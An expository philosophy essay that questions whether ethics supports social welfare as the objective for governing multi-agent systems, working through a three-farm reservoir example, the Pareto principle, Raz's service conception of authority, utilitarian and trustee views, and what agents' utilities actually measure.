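# Social welfare and other objectives for governing multi-agent systems: what ethics supports

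## Agents, system states and governance objectives

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a common environment, so that what happens to each depends on what the others do. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue its own goals, such as a driver in city traffic, a firm in a market, or a program that bids in an auction. Such a program usually acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, called its principal. Many multi-agent systems also have a governance, an authority that influences what the agents do to reach its own objective. For example, a road authority closes streets and sets tolls, and a water board limits how much water farmers may pump.

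To act with purpose, a governance needs a standard for judging some outcomes better than others. The usual standard is social welfare, the combined utility of the agents, and the usual reason for it is the ethical principle that those who govern should serve those they govern. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024), a doctoral thesis in computer science, presents this standard and the reason for it in about a page and adds that other standards are possible. The thesis is mainly about algorithms, but this aside contains most of what people assume when they treat welfare as the obvious thing for a governance to maximise.

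### The model

The thesis builds on the stochastic game, a standard model of agents who interact over time. The model has a set of agents, a set of system states and a set of actions for each agent. A system state describes everything the model records about the system at one moment. At every time step, each agent observes the state and picks an action. These choices form a joint action, and a transition function then gives the next state, or the probabilities of several possible next states, so no agent can settle the outcome alone. *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (Pernpeintner, 2021), an earlier paper by the same author under a different surname, compares the transition function to the laws of nature and the governance to a legislature. The governance can change which actions the agents may take, but not what follows from an action.

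An agent's utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It may or may not also measure what is good for the agent. In a stochastic game, agents receive rewards for each transition and try to maximise the total over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. Welfare economics uses a simpler setup that ranks whole states of a society, such as distributions of income and labour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains. In this setup, *u*ᵢ(*s*) is the utility of agent *i* in state *s*. Ranking only states loses nothing unless the path to a state matters in its own right.

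Oesterle adds a function to the stochastic game, the governance utility *u*, which assigns a real number to every system state. The definition puts no condition on these numbers, so they may be closely related to the agents' utilities or unrelated to them.

### How self-interest can fail everyone

The standard argument for governing even intelligent agents that know what they want is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is agent 1's utility and the second is agent 2's.

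| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for agent 1 either way, and the same is true for agent 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the state in which each gets 2. Neither can do better by changing only its own action, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

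More intelligence does not help, because even an agent that fully understands the dilemma does better by defecting. Oesterle names two ways out. The agents may meet again, so that the threat of later punishment deters defection, or they may be able to agree to cooperate and enforce the agreement. A single round without enforcement offers neither, so something outside the game has to provide repeated interaction or a means of enforcement.

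The thesis illustrates this with an example that has the payoffs above and a third, idle action, which always gives 0 to whoever takes it. Without governance, the agents still settle on mutual defection. If the governance forbids both agents to defect, cooperation becomes each agent's best remaining action whatever the other does, and the sum of utilities rises from 2 to 4. The example includes the idle action because, with only two actions, banning one would leave each agent with no choice.

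Governance is easy here because both agents prefer the new state, so almost any objective that gives weight to their preferences will rank it above the old one. Governance is harder when the agents disagree about which improvement they want.

### Objective and mechanism

Oesterle separates the governance objective, which specifies the states to aim for, from the governance mechanism, which is the means used to pursue them. In a stochastic game, a mechanism can change four things: what the agents observe, what rewards they receive, which actions are available to them, and how the environment responds. Most research focuses on rewards or actions.

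Road traffic shows that a governance's objective is distinct from the means it uses. In one of the road networks simulated in Oesterle's thesis, every driver takes the same route over a short connecting road, and the average journey takes about 17 time units. When the governance closes the connecting road, the drivers divide between two other routes and the average falls to about 15. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which removing a road makes traffic faster. The governance could also pursue shorter journeys with a toll. An authority that cared only about noise or road wear, both of which Oesterle lists as possible objectives, could use the same closures.

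A mechanism can also fail to achieve its objective. In another three-action game from the thesis, the agents reach a total utility of 8 without governance, but banning one action lowers it to 4 because the good outcome depended on that action. This is a flaw in the mechanism, whereas a criticism of the objective must show that the objective is wrong even when governance fully achieves it.

The two are not perfectly distinct. Oesterle also assumes that, between policies with the same expected governance utility, the one that restricts the agents least is preferable. This is a value judgement about how the governance acts, and it has to be a separate rule because *u* ranks only states. Some work on governance does not use a quantity to maximise. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, studies rules that bind the makers of other rules, as a human-rights charter binds a legislature. In that setting,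 a law is assessed by whether it complies with the rules that bind its makers.

### Three farms and a reservoir

Suppose three farms, A, B and C, share a reservoir, and a governance sets the pumping rules. It can bring about four states. The table gives each farm's utility and the water level in each state, along with three ways of combining the utilities.

| State | Farm A | Farm B | Farm C | Water level | Sum | Product | Minimum |
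|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*1 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20% | **20** | 84 | 1 |
| *s*2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 40% | 17 | **144** | 3 |
| *s*3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 13 | 80 | **4** |
| *s*4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | **90%** | 10 | 36 | 3 |

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the list of all agents' utilities in a state into one number for the whole group. The sum, the product and the minimum are all social welfare functions. A governance that maximises the sum chooses *s*1, one that maximises the product chooses *s*2, and one that maximises the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off farm, chooses *s*3. Each of these objectives can be defended as serving the farms, and the question of which has the better defence is left for later. A governance that maximises the water level chooses *s*4 and ranks the four states in exactly the reverse order of the ranking by sum. These differences come from the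 objective alone, because the farms, their utilities and the means of control are the same in every case.

A state utility is any assignment of numbers to system states, such as the water level. Every social welfare function produces a state utility, because it has a value in each state, but a state utility need not depend on the agents' utilities.

Objectives of this wider kind are in use. Pernpeintner describes a simulated smart home with seven two-valued variables, including whether the window is open and whether the heating is on. The governance incurs a cost of 1 in any state where both are true and 0 in every other state. It counts which actions each agent has taken in each state, predicts the next joint action from the counts, and forbids actions until the expected cost falls below a threshold. Without restrictions, one would expect both to be true in 25% of states; the governance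 brought the average cost well below that. The agents' preferences played no part. Their behaviour was randomly generated and most likely did not fit any consistent ranking of the states. There were no utilities to add up, so the governance could not have used social welfare as its objective.

### The Pareto principle and welfarism

Farm A has 5 in *s*3 and 4 in *s*4. Farms B and C both have 4 in *s*3 and 3 in *s*4. Every farm prefers *s*3, and a governance that maximises the water level chooses *s*4 all the same. The principle it breaches is the Pareto principle, which comes in two forms:

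- **Weak form.** If every agent prefers state *s* to state *t*, the governance must rank *s* higher. In symbols: if *u*ᵢ(*s*) > *u*ᵢ(*t*) for every agent *i*, then *u*(*s*) > *u*(*t*).
- **Strong form.** The governance must also rank *s* higher if at least one agent prefers it and none prefers *t*. In symbols: if *u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*) for every *i*, with > for at least one, then *u*(*s*) > *u*(*t*).

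The difference shows up between *s*2 and *s*4. Farms A and B prefer *s*2, while farm C has 3 in both. The weak form is silent here and the strong form requires *s*2 to rank above *s*4. ("Strong" means that the principle demands more of the governance.)

Neither form selects among *s*1, *s*2 and *s*3. All three are Pareto-efficient, because any move from one to another makes some farm worse off. To go further, the governance needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one agent gains more, or is better off, than another. For example, in moving from *s*2 to *s*1, farm A gains 4, farm B gains 1 and farm C loses 2. The net gain of 3 is meaningful only if a unit of utility for farm A is worth the same as a unit for farm C. Oesterle recommends restrictions over rewards partly because rewards work well only on agents that respond to them in comparable ways. This is an advantage of restrictions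 as a mechanism, but using them to maximise a sum of utilities still requires comparing the agents.

Welfarism is the view that the ranking of states may depend only on the agents' utilities in them. Suppose a fifth state has the same utilities as *s*3 (5, 4 and 4) but a water level of 90%. A welfarist governance must treat the two states as equally good. The example needs a fifth state because the original four all have different lists of utilities, so some formula on those lists could reproduce the ranking by water level. The reservoir can still matter under welfarism. If farm C values a full reservoir, its utility already reflects that. But welfarism gives the water no weight beyond what it is worth to the farms.

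People who accept the Pareto principle often accept welfarism too, but neither implies the other. A governance that ranked states only by the gap in utility between the best-off and worst-off farms would be welfarist, because it would use only utilities. But it would violate the Pareto principle, because the gap is 1 in both *s*3 and *s*4, so it would rank them equally even though every farm prefers the same one. A governance that maximised the sum of utilities and used the water level only to break ties would satisfy both forms of the Pareto principle without being welfarist, because it would rank the fifth state above *s*3.

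### What it means for welfare to "arise" from ethics

On this page of the thesis, Oesterle writes that a governance objective may depend on the agents' objectives, include other factors, or be unrelated to the agents' objectives. Oesterle then reports a prevalent principle, that governance should serve the agents, and gives as one reason that the members of a human community often set up its governance themselves. According to Oesterle, making this principle operational leads to social welfare, the collective well-being or utility of all the agents. The step from serving agents to maximising a function of their utilities needs a separate argument, which Oesterle does not give here, apart from saying that maximising welfare can lead to more efficient and more equitable outcomes. The central claim is that social welfare "naturally arises from ethical considerations about multi-agent systems".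 Oesterle adds that it is not the only imaginable objective and that any assignment of utility values to system states can be used.

The meaning of "social welfare" shifts somewhat within the thesis. On this page the function may be linear or nonlinear and may include external factors such as environmental conditions. That would allow the water level to count again, but the function would no longer be welfarist. Later in the thesis welfare is simply the sum of utilities, and Oesterle points out there that a sum does not reflect how utility is distributed. So ethics might support the ranking that puts *s*1 first, or a whole family of rankings that differ on the reservoir.

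"Arises" is looser still, and there are at least three things it could mean.

On the entailment reading, sound ethical premises imply that governance should pursue welfare, and pursuing anything else is an ethical mistake. If welfare is the sum, then *s*1 is the only acceptable choice for the reservoir. This claim is very strong, because a single defensible ethical view that favours *s*2 or *s*3 is enough to defeat it.

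The default reading is more modest: a governance should aim at welfare unless someone gives a good reason to pursue another objective. Someone who wants to protect the water level would have to give such a reason, for example that a village downstream depends on the reservoir. Anyone who defends this reading must explain why the burden of proof falls on those who propose other objectives, and what sort of reason would meet it.

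On the permission reading, ethics merely permits welfare as an objective. Even that is disputable. In *s*1 farm C has 1, although the governance could have given it 4, and anyone who thinks farm C is entitled to a decent minimum will say that the governance may not choose *s*1. Permission also gives no reason to prefer welfare to any other permitted objective.

The default reading seems to me the closest fit to the text, though nothing in it settles the matter.

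The entailment reading is hard to reconcile with a later chapter, where Oesterle calls Pareto efficiency a relatively unquestionable aim but says that the choice among Pareto-efficient outcomes mostly has no right or wrong answer. If ethics entailed the sum, *s*1 would be the right answer. Under the permission reading, the word "naturally" adds nothing. The end of the thesis also fits a default better than a proof. Oesterle assumes there that the governance objective embodies a "greater good" that makes restrictions acceptable, and concedes that this presumes all the agents agree on what the greater good is. The three farms do not agree, since A and B like *s*1 best and it is the worst of the four states for C.

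The remark that any assignment of utilities to states "can" be used is similarly loose. It is true mathematically, because the definition of *u* accepts any function. A learning algorithm will maximise the water level as readily as the sum, or even a function that gives the highest number to whichever state leaves the farms with least. But the fact that the model accepts an objective is no evidence that it is ethically permissible for a governance to adopt it, so the ethical case for welfare has to come from the principle that governance should serve the agents.

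## The argument that governance should serve the agents

Several unstated steps separate the principle that governance should serve the agents from the conclusion that it should maximise social welfare. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The members of a community set up its governance.
2. So the governance should serve them.
3. To serve them is to promote what is good for each of them.
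4. An agent's utility measures what is good for that agent.
5. One number can combine the utilities of all the agents.
6. The governance should make that number as large as possible.

The move from premise 2 to welfare is only partly technical, although Oesterle's word for it, "operationalizing", suggests that all of it is. Premise 1 is a factual claim. Premises 2, 3 and 6 are moral claims about what a governance owes to the agents. Premises 4 and 5 are partly technical, since someone has to estimate the utilities and choose a formula, but they also involve moral judgements about whether getting what one prefers is good for one and how much one agent's gain counts against another's loss. Later sections examine both, and this one grants them for the sake of argument.

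### Why origin does not settle purpose

Oesterle claims only that premise 1 often holds. For example, farmers set up irrigation associations, and the owners of flats elect a board to run their building. But some governments began with a conquest, and if premise 2 depended on premise 1, those governments would owe their subjects nothing. But most people would say that a conqueror's duty to serve the population is at least as strong as an elected board's duty to serve the owners.

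Even where premise 1 is true, premise 2 does not follow, because knowing who set up an institution does not tell us whom it should benefit. Donors who set up a hospital do so for the patients, and neighbours who form a committee to restore a river may get nothing out of its work.

One could repair the step by adding that an institution should pursue the purpose its founders gave it, and that the members of a community set up its governance for their own benefit. The argument then works for the irrigation association, but it gives a very different result for many artificial systems, which have a designer or an owner. Suppose a company runs an online marketplace in which thousands of sellers use pricing programs. The company wrote the rules, so on the repaired argument the rules should serve the company. In the lecture slides *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh treats this as a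 standard case, in which an owner uses software to wield power over other people and the ethical questions concern the owner and how it uses that power. Anyone who thinks the company owes the sellers something, such as an honest ranking of their offers, needs a reason other than who founded the marketplace. The obvious candidate is that the sellers must follow the rules and live with the consequences.

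Another response is to make premise 1 true by design. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, define governance as an activity in which the stakeholders of a system try to align its norms with their values. In their example, driverless car transport, the stakeholders include owners, passengers, the public, insurers, manufacturers and regulators. After deliberating, these parties might agree that a manufacturer may record data about a car's operation but may not share it without consent, or that an owner may not run an uncertified car but may override the device that disables it by declaring an emergency. The members set up this governance themselves to serve their own values. They end up with a list of commitments, prohibitions and powers for which particular parties are accountable, without needing to add up anyone's utility. So premises 1 and 2 can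 hold in a system that does not need premise 6.

Origin may still matter to the separate question of who has the right to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) discusses an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons in which one state annexes part of another by force and then secures every morally urgent end for the people who live there. Simmons takes the example to show that governing well does not give the annexing state a right to rule. If he is right, a system of governance needs some further connection to the people it governs, but that connection would not determine which outcomes it should aim for.

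### Raz's service conception of authority

The best-known defence of the idea that authority exists to serve is in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His argument does not use premise 1. Raz asks when one person's directives can give another a duty to obey. Two of his principles matter most here. The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The normal justification thesis holds that the normal way to establish authority over someone is to show that they would probably comply better with those reasons by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly.

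Suppose a water board sets a pumping quota for a farm. The farm already has reasons to keep its crops alive, save water for next summer and leave its neighbours their share. But the board can see how much the neighbours are pumping and the farm cannot, so the farm will probably act better on its own reasons if it keeps to the quota. Raz adds that a legitimate directive pre-empts the reasons behind it. The farm should not weigh the quota alongside its own estimate of what the reservoir can bear, because the board has already taken that into account and the farm would be counting it twice.

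This supports premise 2, since the authority's standing depends on what it does for the people under it. It supports the later premises much less. The reasons that apply to farm A include duties to farms B and C, so the board may serve farm A, in Raz's sense, by making it do something that is bad for it. The reasons also don't have to match anyone's preferences. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that Raz thinks all reasons for action derive from what is valuable, and that whether someone has a reason generally does not depend on what that person believes. A farmer who wants to pump the reservoir dry may have no good reason to do so, and if so, the board can stop the farmer without failing to serve that farmer.

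Raz's account doesn't add up utilities across agents either, because its test applies to one subject at a time. A board that chooses *s*1, which has the largest sum of utilities, leaves farm C with a utility of 1. To have authority over farm C, the board would have to show that farm C follows its own reasons better by obeying. Farm C probably has some reason to make sacrifices for its neighbours, but neither of Raz's theses implies that this reason outweighs its other reasons whenever the neighbours gain more than farm C loses.

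Critics have mostly attacked the claim that service is enough for authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that better compliance with one's reasons is the wrong kind of reason for recognising someone's authority. A neighbour who is a hydrologist might give farm A excellent instructions about pumping, but this hardly entitles the neighbour to demand obedience. *The Role of Authority* similarly objects that being able to play a useful role does not by itself put anyone in authority. Raz's later article *The Problem of Authority* considers whether consent or membership of a community might supply the bond between rulers and ruled. These objections have little bearing on premise 2, which concerns what a governance should do once it governs. One can agree with Darwall that the hydrologist has no right to give orders and still think that a water board which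 does have that right must use it for the farms.

Another difficulty, which matters more for systems run by algorithms, is whether subjects can know that an authority is legitimate. In the later article, Raz says they must be able to know this, because otherwise they could not reliably use the authority to act better on their reasons. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that subjects can know when his conditions hold. The doubt is greater when a learning algorithm changes the permitted actions from one moment to the next and the agents see only which actions have disappeared. Oesterle's criteria for successful governance include a clear goal and a mechanism that agents or outside observers can understand, and Oesterle says that the governance utility will capture all the criteria. But because that utility ranks only states, two mechanisms that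 lead to the same states get the same score, even if the agents can understand only one of them.

### Bentham and Goodin on the end of government

Utilitarians argue more directly for welfare. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, held that the business of government is to promote the happiness of society, and that the interest of a community is only the sum of its members' interests. Together, these claims provide most of the premises the argument needs, including the reason for adding up individual welfare.

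Bentham's best-known formula is less exact. In 1776 he wrote of "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", but the choice that produces the most happiness may not benefit the most people. If a new pumping rule raises farm A's utility by 5 units and lowers that of farms B and C by 1 unit each, total utility rises by 3 but two of the three farms are worse off. Goodin notes in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that critics delight in calling the formula a mathematical impossibility and that Bentham later preferred to speak simply of the greatest happiness. By that later version, the new rule is an improvement.

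Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, makes the most developed case for applying this standard to governments. He concedes that utilitarianism is a poor code for private life, because nobody wants to live like Gradgrind, Dickens's parody of a utilitarian in *Hard Times*, and the calculations would leave no time to act on the results. In personal matters, he argues, utilitarianism itself recommends relying on rules and good character instead of calculating each time. He thinks the special circumstances of public life favour applying the theory openly. In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), he adds that the duty to do so comes with the role and falls on citizens and voters as well as officials.

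Much of the case is about information. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, Goodin considers it appropriate for officials to deal in aggregates and averages. This makes sense for a ministry that knows how a tax will affect the average household but not each individual one. The argument only partly fits artificial governance, because a program that governs a small multi-agent system may have a complete record of what each agent did in each state. Lack of information about individuals would then not justify relying on averages. The same review reports that Goodin wants officials to follow rules that have good effects overall, rather than do whatever they expect to maximise utility in each case. Choosing new restrictions at every time step because they raise expected welfare is close to what he rules out.

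The larger problem is that utilitarianism supports premise 2 only because it already includes premise 6. For a utilitarian, governments should serve people because everyone should produce the greatest benefit, and governments are well placed to do so. That position is coherent, but it can't be used to argue from service to maximisation. Utilitarianism also gives no special weight to the people under a particular government. Goodin adopts a definition on which outcomes are better the more they benefit "all concerned", which would include villagers downstream of the reservoir whom the water board does not govern.

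### Governors as trustees

In the law of trusts, a trustee manages property for the benefit of others. The trustee must keep to the terms set by the trust's creator, put the beneficiaries' interests before their own, and treat the beneficiaries impartially. John Locke applied this model to politics in the seventeenth century. He held that a legislature has its power on trust, for limited ends, and that the people may remove it if it betrays that trust. He also thought that even consent could not entitle a government to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

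The trustee model avoids the weakness in premise 1, because the creator of a trust and its beneficiaries are often different people. A parent can set up a trust for children who had no say in it, and the trustee's duties to them are just as strong. Similarly, a designer could build governance for agents who took no part in creating it and still place it under a duty to serve them. But anyone using this model must first show that the governance is in a trustee's position. This is easier to show for a public water board, which should not pursue interests of its own, than for the company that owns the marketplace. The company may seek a profit, and its duties to sellers seem closer to fair dealing than to a trustee's loyalty.

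Where the model does apply, it supports duties to each beneficiary within the terms of the trust. A trustee who holds separate shares for three siblings may not empty one sibling's share because the other two would enjoy the money more. The terms could instruct the trustee to maximise the siblings' combined welfare, but trusteeship does not itself include that duty.

Other theories of authority give governments an even narrower task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name functionalism for theories on which a state's rule is legitimate insofar as it is necessary for certain morally mandatory ends. Proposed ends include rescue from violent disorder and a minimally just system of cooperation. The ends have to be urgent because they are meant to justify coercing people who never consented. For the reservoir, keeping the water from running out and keeping every farm in business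 might qualify. Raising the farms' total utility from 17 to 20 probably would not, so a functionalist could give a water board the power to prevent disaster but not the power to enforce whatever makes the total largest.

### Serving each agent and maximising the total

Premise 3 is about what is good for each agent, and premise 6 is about a total. They conflict when a larger total requires a loss for someone, as when moving from *s*2 to *s*1 benefits farms A and B at farm C's expense. One can say that the governance has served the farms as a group, but farm C may reasonably reply that, under the argument, governance was supposed to benefit each of them.

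Sometimes maximising a total does serve everyone in the long run. Suppose ten drivers use a congested road every morning, and sending one of them on a detour adds 40 minutes to that driver's trip but saves each of the other nine 5 minutes. Total travel time falls by 5 minutes. If the drivers take turns, then over ten days each loses 40 minutes once and saves 5 minutes nine times, so everyone comes out 5 minutes ahead. If the same driver always takes the detour, because of where that driver lives, the total is just as good but that driver loses 40 minutes every day. Farm C is more like that driver. Whether everyone gains over time therefore depends on how the losses are distributed, which the total doesn't show.

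People who serve several clients often have duties that don't require them to maximize anything. Suppose the three farms hire an engineer to manage the reservoir and instruct her to let no farm fall below 3. That excludes *s*1. She may then choose *s*2, which has the largest sum among the remaining states, giving up 3 units of total utility so that farm C gets its minimum. If her contract instead forbids her to let the reservoir fall below half full, only *s*3 and *s*4 remain, and she should choose *s*3 because all the farms prefer it. In both cases she gives up a larger total, but it would be strange to say that she isn't serving her clients.

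A defender of premise 6 might answer that the engineer is still maximising something. If every state in which a farm has less than 3 gets a score of minus 1,000, and every other state gets the sum of its utilities, then the engineer is choosing the state with the highest score. This is correct, but it removes most of the content of premise 6, since almost any consistent way of choosing between states maximises some number. The answer also fails for the contract about the water level unless the score depends on the water as well as the utilities, but premise 5 mentions only the utilities.

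A better reply from farms A and B is that they lose 5 units between them when the engineer chooses *s*2 over *s*1, while farm C gains 2. They can ask why their losses should count for less. One answer is that farm C is much worse off, and another is that every client is entitled to a minimum. Both are moral judgements that go beyond the idea of service, but so is the judgement that a unit of utility matters equally whichever farm receives it, which the sum requires. If utility measures what is good for each farm, the idea of service does rule out *s*4 when *s*3 is available, because choosing *s*4 makes every farm worse off and no duty to the farms could explain that. Service thus directly supports the weak Pareto principle, but it leaves open the choice between *s*1, *s*2 and *s*3.

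Researchers designing software that serves several people have faced this choice in practice. In a set of slides, Singh reports simulations of personal assistants that decide how widely to share a user's whereabouts, which also affects the user's companions. Singh compares strategies by the average utility of the people involved and the utility of the worst-off person, among other measures. In a simulated society of mostly cautious people, assistants that chose the most common sharing policy reached an average of 1.55, and the worst-off person got 1.01. A strategy called Yumbo, which weighs the total shortfall in what people value against the largest single shortfall, reached an average of 1.54, and the worst-off person got 1.23. Strictly maximising the average would favour the common policy, for a gain of 0.01 that could easily be noise. In the other three simulated societies, Yumbo did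 better on both measures, so looking after the worst-off person does not always lower the average.

### Autonomy and the least intervention

Governance that works by restriction takes options away from the agents it is supposed to serve. Oesterle asks what justifies this when the agents are human, and how severe an intervention may be even if other goals justify it. Oesterle also gives three practical reasons for keeping intervention to a minimum. If the governance does not know the agents' preferences, it can achieve social welfare only by leaving them room to act on those preferences. Agents may also lose interest in taking part in a system, such as a market, that restricts them heavily. And agents who each solve their own problem can find solutions that might be hard or impossible for a central optimiser to replicate, especially in a large system.

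All three reasons treat autonomy as a means to good results. They are good reasons, but they no longer apply once a governance knows the agents' preferences, has enough computing power and can keep the agents from leaving. Someone who thinks people should run their own lives would still object to such a governance, probably more strongly.

Oesterle's rule of least restriction gives autonomy little weight, because it only breaks ties between policies with the same governance utility. Suppose that closing one pump brings the farms' total to 19.9 and closing ten brings it to 20. The rule does not apply because the totals differ, so the governance closes ten pumps.

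Raz gives personal choice stronger protection. Besides the two theses described above, his account includes what Kirby calls the independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz values autonomy because people partly create what is valuable in their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. An authority might therefore know better than a person which career would suit that person and still have no right to choose it. Quotas for a shared reservoir meet the condition more easily, because what farm A pumps directly affects everyone else. Oesterle's rule would preserve a large enough area of personal choice only if removing it brought no gain at all, whereas Raz's condition keeps the governance out of some areas even when it could produce a better result. The condition concerns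 persons, however, so a bidding program with no projects of its own would have a claim to be left alone only on behalf of its principal.

### Is the largest total the best state of affairs?

Much of the appeal of Premise 6 comes from the thought that if *s*1 contains more good than *s*2, then *s*1 is the better state of affairs, and it seems perverse to bring about the worse one on purpose. This is consequentialist reasoning. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends on how good its outcome is, and utilitarianism is the version that measures outcomes by welfare.

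The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, argued that it is sometimes permissible to do less than what a utilitarian would call best overall. More fundamentally, she doubted that "a good state of affairs" means anything in the sense consequentialists need. We know what it is for a state to be good for farm A, or good from the point of view of someone who has bet on the harvest, but it is much less clear what it is for a state to be good from no one's point of view. The phrase does have a use within morality, where it describes the kind of thing a benevolent person wants for others. But benevolence is one virtue among several, and justice may forbid taking water from farm C to benefit farms A and B. A person who refuses to take it has not preferred a worse world to a better one, because there is no ranking of worlds independent of what justice allows.

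Consequentialists can reply that we make such comparisons all the time. A flood that kills ten people is worse than a flood that kills one, and an observer with no stake in either can see that. Foot need not deny this, because a benevolent person hopes for fewer deaths and no other virtue conflicts with that hope here. Consequentialists also have a reply that is harder to answer and doesn't use the disputed phrase. If it is wrong to push a farm below a decent minimum, they can argue, there should be as few such wrongs as possible, so a board should push one farm below the minimum if this would prevent the same thing from happening to five others. A follower of Foot must answer that a duty not to wrong farm C is different from a goal of minimising wrongs, just as a duty to keep one's promises is different from a goal of maximising how many promises are kept. Many people find that answer convincing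 for promises, but less convincing for farms as the number at risk grows.

Her doubt has a more limited effect on a governance than on a private person. A water board's office gives it a point of view. If its charge is to maximise the farms' combined output, then *s*1 is better than *s*2 by the standard of that office. But the board cannot defend the charge by pointing out that *s*1 is the better state, because *s*1 is better only by the charge's own standard. Whoever writes the charge could just as well include a minimum for each farm, and by that standard *s*2 would be better.

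## Whose utility counts, and what utility measures

Premise 4 of the argument for welfare is that an agent's utility measures what is good for that agent. Whether this is true depends on where the utility numbers come from. Economists use "utility" for numbers that represent an agent's choices, programmers often use it for the reward signal they write for a learning program, and philosophers often use it for well-being. The premise needs the philosophers' sense, but a model of a multi-agent system normally contains only choices or rewards.

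### Choices, rewards and well-being

Farm A prefers *s*1 to *s*2 and *s*2 to *s*3, and any three descending numbers would represent that order. To learn more than the order, economists look at choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Farm A's utilities of 12, 8 and 5 imply that it is indifferent between *s*2 for certain and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of *s*1 and a 4/7 chance of *s*3, since 3/7 × 12 + 4/7 × 5 = 8. But utilities of 24, 16 and 10 imply the same choices, and so do 112, 108 and 105. Farm A's choices fit all three lists equally well, so they cannot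 show how well off it is.

Choices reveal even less without some assumption about the chooser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that an observer who sees only what people do cannot rule out that they are minimising the satisfaction of their own preferences, even by looking for the simplest explanation. We would not conclude this about a farmer who irrigates in a drought, because we already have some idea of what is good for farmers.

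A programmer gives a device its reward function to make it do something useful, such as reach a destination quickly. Oesterle's agents can be people or devices, so adding up their utilities mixes numbers chosen by a programmer with the utilities of people. Chatbot developers often fit the reward to human judgements instead of writing it by hand, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A high reward then means the answer is good, but doesn't show whether the chatbot or the rater is better off.

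Well-being is what is good for someone in itself. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth doesn't qualify because it is valuable only as a means to other things. Having good qualities is also different from having well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Likewise, a program can do its job well without benefiting from it.

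Economists once distinguished people's choices from their well-being. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) recounts that A. C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and used what people would pay as an indirect measure of it. Later welfare economists instead treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi, for example, wrote in 1977 that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If he is right, premise 4 is true of people almost by definition. It still needs a defence for programs, which may have a reward function but no wants.

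### A program with doubled rewards

Suppose programs P and Q share a network link, and the governance must choose between two schedules, *x* and *y*. P's owner then edits one line of code to double every reward P receives.

| Schedule | Program P | Program Q | Sum before the edit | Sum after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 | 5 | **8** | 11 |
| *y* | 5 | 2 | 7 | **12** |

P behaves as before. It looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, and doubling every reward doubles every policy's total, so the same policy still has the highest. But governance that adds up rewards now chooses *y* instead of *x*. Q's owner can reverse this by doubling Q's rewards too, which makes the sums 16 and 14. If the numbers measured well-being, an owner could not change them at will, because P's number would double only if P became twice as well off.

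This assumes that P always finds its best policy. In a common model of less reliable agents, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks good options. Doubling *U* then makes P pick its favourite option more often. But doubling β has exactly the same effect, so someone who watches P still cannot tell whether it has larger rewards or makes fewer mistakes.

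The governance could remove the incentive to inflate rewards by rescaling each program's rewards to run from 0 to 1. P would then get 0 in *x* and 1 in *y*, and Q would get 1 in *x* and 0 in *y*. The two schedules would tie, even if Q delivered hospital alerts and P downloaded wallpaper. Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them would also cancel the effect of the edit, but it wouldn't give the hospital alerts more weight. To weigh the programs properly, the governance needs information about how the schedules affect people.

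### When preferences and well-being come apart

For people, premise 4 rests on the desire theory of well-being, on which it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to. The theory is attractive because a governance that follows it can serve people without deciding for them what a good life is. Heathwood also argues for the theory directly, on the grounds that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things in which she will never take any interest.

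The simplest objection is that people want things because they are misinformed. Heathwood imagines someone who longs for cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual reply is to count only what he would want if he knew all the facts. Heathwood illustrates a problem with this reply using an example from James Griffin. Griffin might love caviar if he had enough experience of it, but giving him caviar now does him no good if he dislikes it. Perhaps, then, what is good for Griffin is what a fully informed Griffin would want for his actual, uninformed self. But the informed Griffin might despise the uninformed one, and if we stipulate that he wants only what is good for his uninformed self, the definition is circular.

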